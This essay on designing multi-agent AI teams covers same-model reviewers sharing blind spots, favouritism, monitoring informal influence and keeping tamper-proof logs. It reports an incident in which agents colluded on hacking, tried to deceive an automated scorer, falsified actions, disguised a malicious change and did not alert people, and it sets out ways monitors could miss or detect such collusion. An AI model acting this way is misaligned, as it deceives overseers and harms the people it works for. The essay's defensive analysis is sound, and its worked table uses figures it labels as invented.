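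Permissions also have to cover every resource that the agents share. OpenAI intended to isolate its agents, but they all used a service that wasn't designed to keep users apart. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and by 8 July newly launched agents were again exchanging messages through the same service.

Another design choice is whether silence counts as consent. It did under the 40-second veto, so an agent could proceed because nobody had time to object. The release lock in the software team avoids this by requiring the manager's explicit approval. This is an inference from how permissions work, and no experiment in either case tested it.

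The other agents' messages can still sway the manager's decision, so the harness could show the manager the test results before it reads the discussion. A person should approve any action that can't be undone. Both suggestions are also inferences.

### Reviewers that share a blind spot

Five copies of a model may provide much less protection than five separate reviewers, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. In the Claude town, 98% of 332 votes were in favour, compared with about 55% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 85% as a rubber stamp. The Claude town's proposals may have been better, so the comparison suggests a shared leaning but does not prove one.

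In the July incident, hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. They had wrongly concluded from the same paper that the scoring system would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained their answers. They did correct one another on other questions. When an agent predicted the next wave of system resets from very little evidence, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. These are only two examples, but correction may work better when agents can observe an outcome than when they all rely on the same interpretation.

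When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze agent transcripts, the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change with a harmless description, and the reviewing agent did not make the deception clear. A second reviewer running the same model wrote that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change.

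A company can use different models for its reviewers and collect their votes before they read one another's opinions. It should also test the team at the size and with the mix of models it will deploy, since larger groups can settle on positions that a small pilot does not reveal. Emergence World gives another reason to test the mix, although its evidence comes from one reported run.

### A check for a five-agent review team

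Suppose five agents running on the same model review a company's software changes. One has the title of lead reviewer, and a change needs three approvals for release. To test the agents, the company prepares 200 changes, each with a known fault. It also prepares 200 sound ones, so that a team can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

The reviewers first vote separately, and each misses 20 of the 200 faults, or 10%. If their mistakes were independent, at least three of the five would miss the same fault with probability

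10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086.

The team would then approve about 1.7 of the 200 faulty changes. The table compares this number with invented results from five versions of the test.

| Version | Faulty changes approved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Expected if mistakes are independent | 1.7 |
| Same model, separate votes | 14 |
| Five different models, separate votes | 3 |
| Same model, votes after discussion | 32 |
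| As above, but an ordinary reviewer wrongly approves first | 44 |
| As above, but the lead reviewer wrongly approves first | 70 |

The team approves 14 faulty changes when voting separately, about eight times as many as expected. Reviewers may also miss the same faults because some are hard for any reviewer to find. The mixed team helps rule this out. If each of its members also misses 10% of the faults but the team approves only three faulty changes, most of the overlap in the first team's mistakes comes from the shared model.

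Discussion more than doubles the number of faulty approvals in this example, so the company should count the votes cast before discussion. In the last two versions, the company writes the first message itself and changes only the sender, so the difference of 26 approvals, or 13 percentage points, measures the effect of the lead's title. The standard error of this difference is about 4.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

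The company would then make its adjustments and repeat the test, again including sound work, because a mixed team that finds more faults but rejects half of the good work may be no improvement. The company can also use the same material to test for favouritism by attributing each piece of work once to an author in the reviewers' group and once to an outsider.

### Stopping favouritism early

Chen's agents stayed close to neutral after an even-handed history, so a developer could try to make a team's early history even-handed, for example by rotating which agents work together and hiding authors' names from reviewers during the first tasks. This produces a real record of fair treatment, whereas a scripted history would give the agents false beliefs about their colleagues. But Chen's agents were sharing points, so we can only infer that the same approach would work for code reviews.

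The early period can be very short. Akkil and colleagues saw the towns diverge within the first week, but on the OpenAI agents' message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours. A developer should therefore define the controlled period by the number of interactions rather than by days.

Records of individual conduct can also help, because the stronger models in Chen's study gave an individual's record more weight than the group's when the two conflicted. But the records have to be accurate. In Emergence World's mixed town, an automated judge flagged 28 possible deceptions. Using the credit ledger and other logs, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 12, found that seven were false alarms, and could not check the other nine. Some of the study's false alarms were truthful complaints about real thefts or arson, so an agent that reported a colleague could have ended up with a bad record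 itself.

The records also have to identify the right agent. Any agent on the July message board could post under any name, and one accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. The agents responded by introducing digital signatures, and at least 19 published keys, but one still acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A harness should therefore attach the sender's identity and record the action itself.

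A system can hide agents' names from reviewers and still keep a record of each agent's work. The reviewer can see a change without the author's name, while the software uses past results to decide which agent gets the next task. Nobody has yet tested this combination on the kind of favouritism that Chen measured.

Chen found that after favouritism or misconduct, a public reprimand by the group best restored members' attachment to the group. The July agents also sometimes corrected each other in public. When one asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. But the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the attack too, and recruiters used public pressure to make agents keep promises to run damaging experiments. Public correction strengthens whatever norm the group already has. We infer from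 this that corrections in a company's system should refer to a rule that the agents cannot change.

### When people are outside the group

Agents might protect one another at the expense of the people they work for. But neither Wang and colleagues nor Soffer and colleagues found a general bias against humans in their experiments, and the July incident is ambiguous.

METR searched the transcripts for agents that considered telling a person about the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, and none of them did so. Some took their concerns to the message board instead and treated it as an authority. The agents gave ordinary reasons for not telling a person, either that reporting was not their task or that they saw no way to reach anyone. Their behavior could also reflect a boundary between agents and humans. METR also found that the agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people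 and mostly wanted to deceive the automated scoring system.

A company can give every agent a simple tool for reporting problems to a person and instructions on when to use it. It is unknown whether this would have changed anything in July. The company can test the tool by planting the same violation in several runs, committed by a fellow agent in some and by a human user in others, with and without the tool. If agents report humans but protect one another even when reporting is easy, that is evidence that they treat humans as outsiders. If the tool removes the difference, the agents' silence was probably due to the system's design.

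### Monitoring influence

A company also needs to notice when an agent without an official rank starts to direct others. METR's tracing of assignments is a useful example because it follows work through several agents. The sample was only 30, though, so the true share of agents that the first coordinator's instructions reached could be from about 15% to 50%.

Counting messages alone would not reveal this kind of influence, as the café example showed. A monitor could also record which agents propose work, which carry it out, and which reply to each other when their tasks don't require it. It should compare these patterns with normal runs on similar tasks, since a testing agent may be busy only because its job requires it. The July message board filled so quickly that a daily report would have come too late.

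*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes dedicated overseers that can slow agents down, randomise their interactions or call in a person. It recommends monitoring results as well as communication, including the contents of tool calls and changes to memory. A monitor that read only the official chat would have missed the July messages, which went through a service meant for something else.

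Results and messages can also give conflicting evidence of collusion. *Colosseum* (2026), which audits agents for collusion, notes that a coalition may fail to benefit because it coordinates badly or safeguards stop it. A company that monitors only results would miss a failed attempt, while one that monitors only messages might mistake harmless boasting for collusion.

The logs need to be kept where the agents cannot alter them. In at least 96 of the July transcripts, agents had falsified actions, although METR saw only small tests of this. Reliable logs would also help outside investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigators to examine, among other questions, whether different copies of a model colluded.

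METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the overseer should run on a different model from the agents it monitors, and that people should read a sample of the transcripts. Both recommendations are inferences, and a different model may have its own blind spots.

### Why some self-organisation is worth keeping

A company could respond to these risks by fixing every role and allowing agents to take orders only from a manager, but it would lose some of the benefits of letting agents organize themselves. In Dochkina's experiments, agents that chose their own contributions after reading earlier work did better than agents under a central coordinator. METR also believes that the July agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. Their purpose was harmful, but a legitimate team would benefit from the same ability to share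 discoveries or take over from a colleague that has stopped responding.

In a more benign example from Emergence World, the two Claude agents in the mixed town developed a small research programme, in which one published a statistical analysis that cited the other's work and registered four predictions in advance. Akkil and colleagues did not verify the analysis's conclusions, so this is evidence of coordination but not of good research.

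A rigid hierarchy is also a safety risk, because every agent below the manager may carry out a bad order. The results of Choi and colleagues suggest that the title of manager may also make an agent less willing to accept correction. In July, an agent with no formal authority stopped the email to the dataset owner because anyone could object. That safeguard would not have existed if only the manager could object.

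Informal leaders can pass on bad orders just as well, as the recruiters did. A better design would separate how work is divided from who can take actions that could cause serious harm. Agents could choose their own tasks and follow whichever colleague had the best plan, but releases, deletions and contact with outsiders would be restricted by enforced permissions. Any agent could pause one of these actions, but only an authorised agent or a person could start one. A person would need to review repeated pauses, or one stubborn or mistaken agent could block the whole team.

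This arrangement is a proposal based on several separate findings, and nobody in these studies has tested it as a whole. Dochkina's results suggest that the benefit of free roles depends on the model. A company can test this for itself by giving the same tasks and permissions to a team with fixed roles and a team with free roles, then counting harmful actions as well as finished work.
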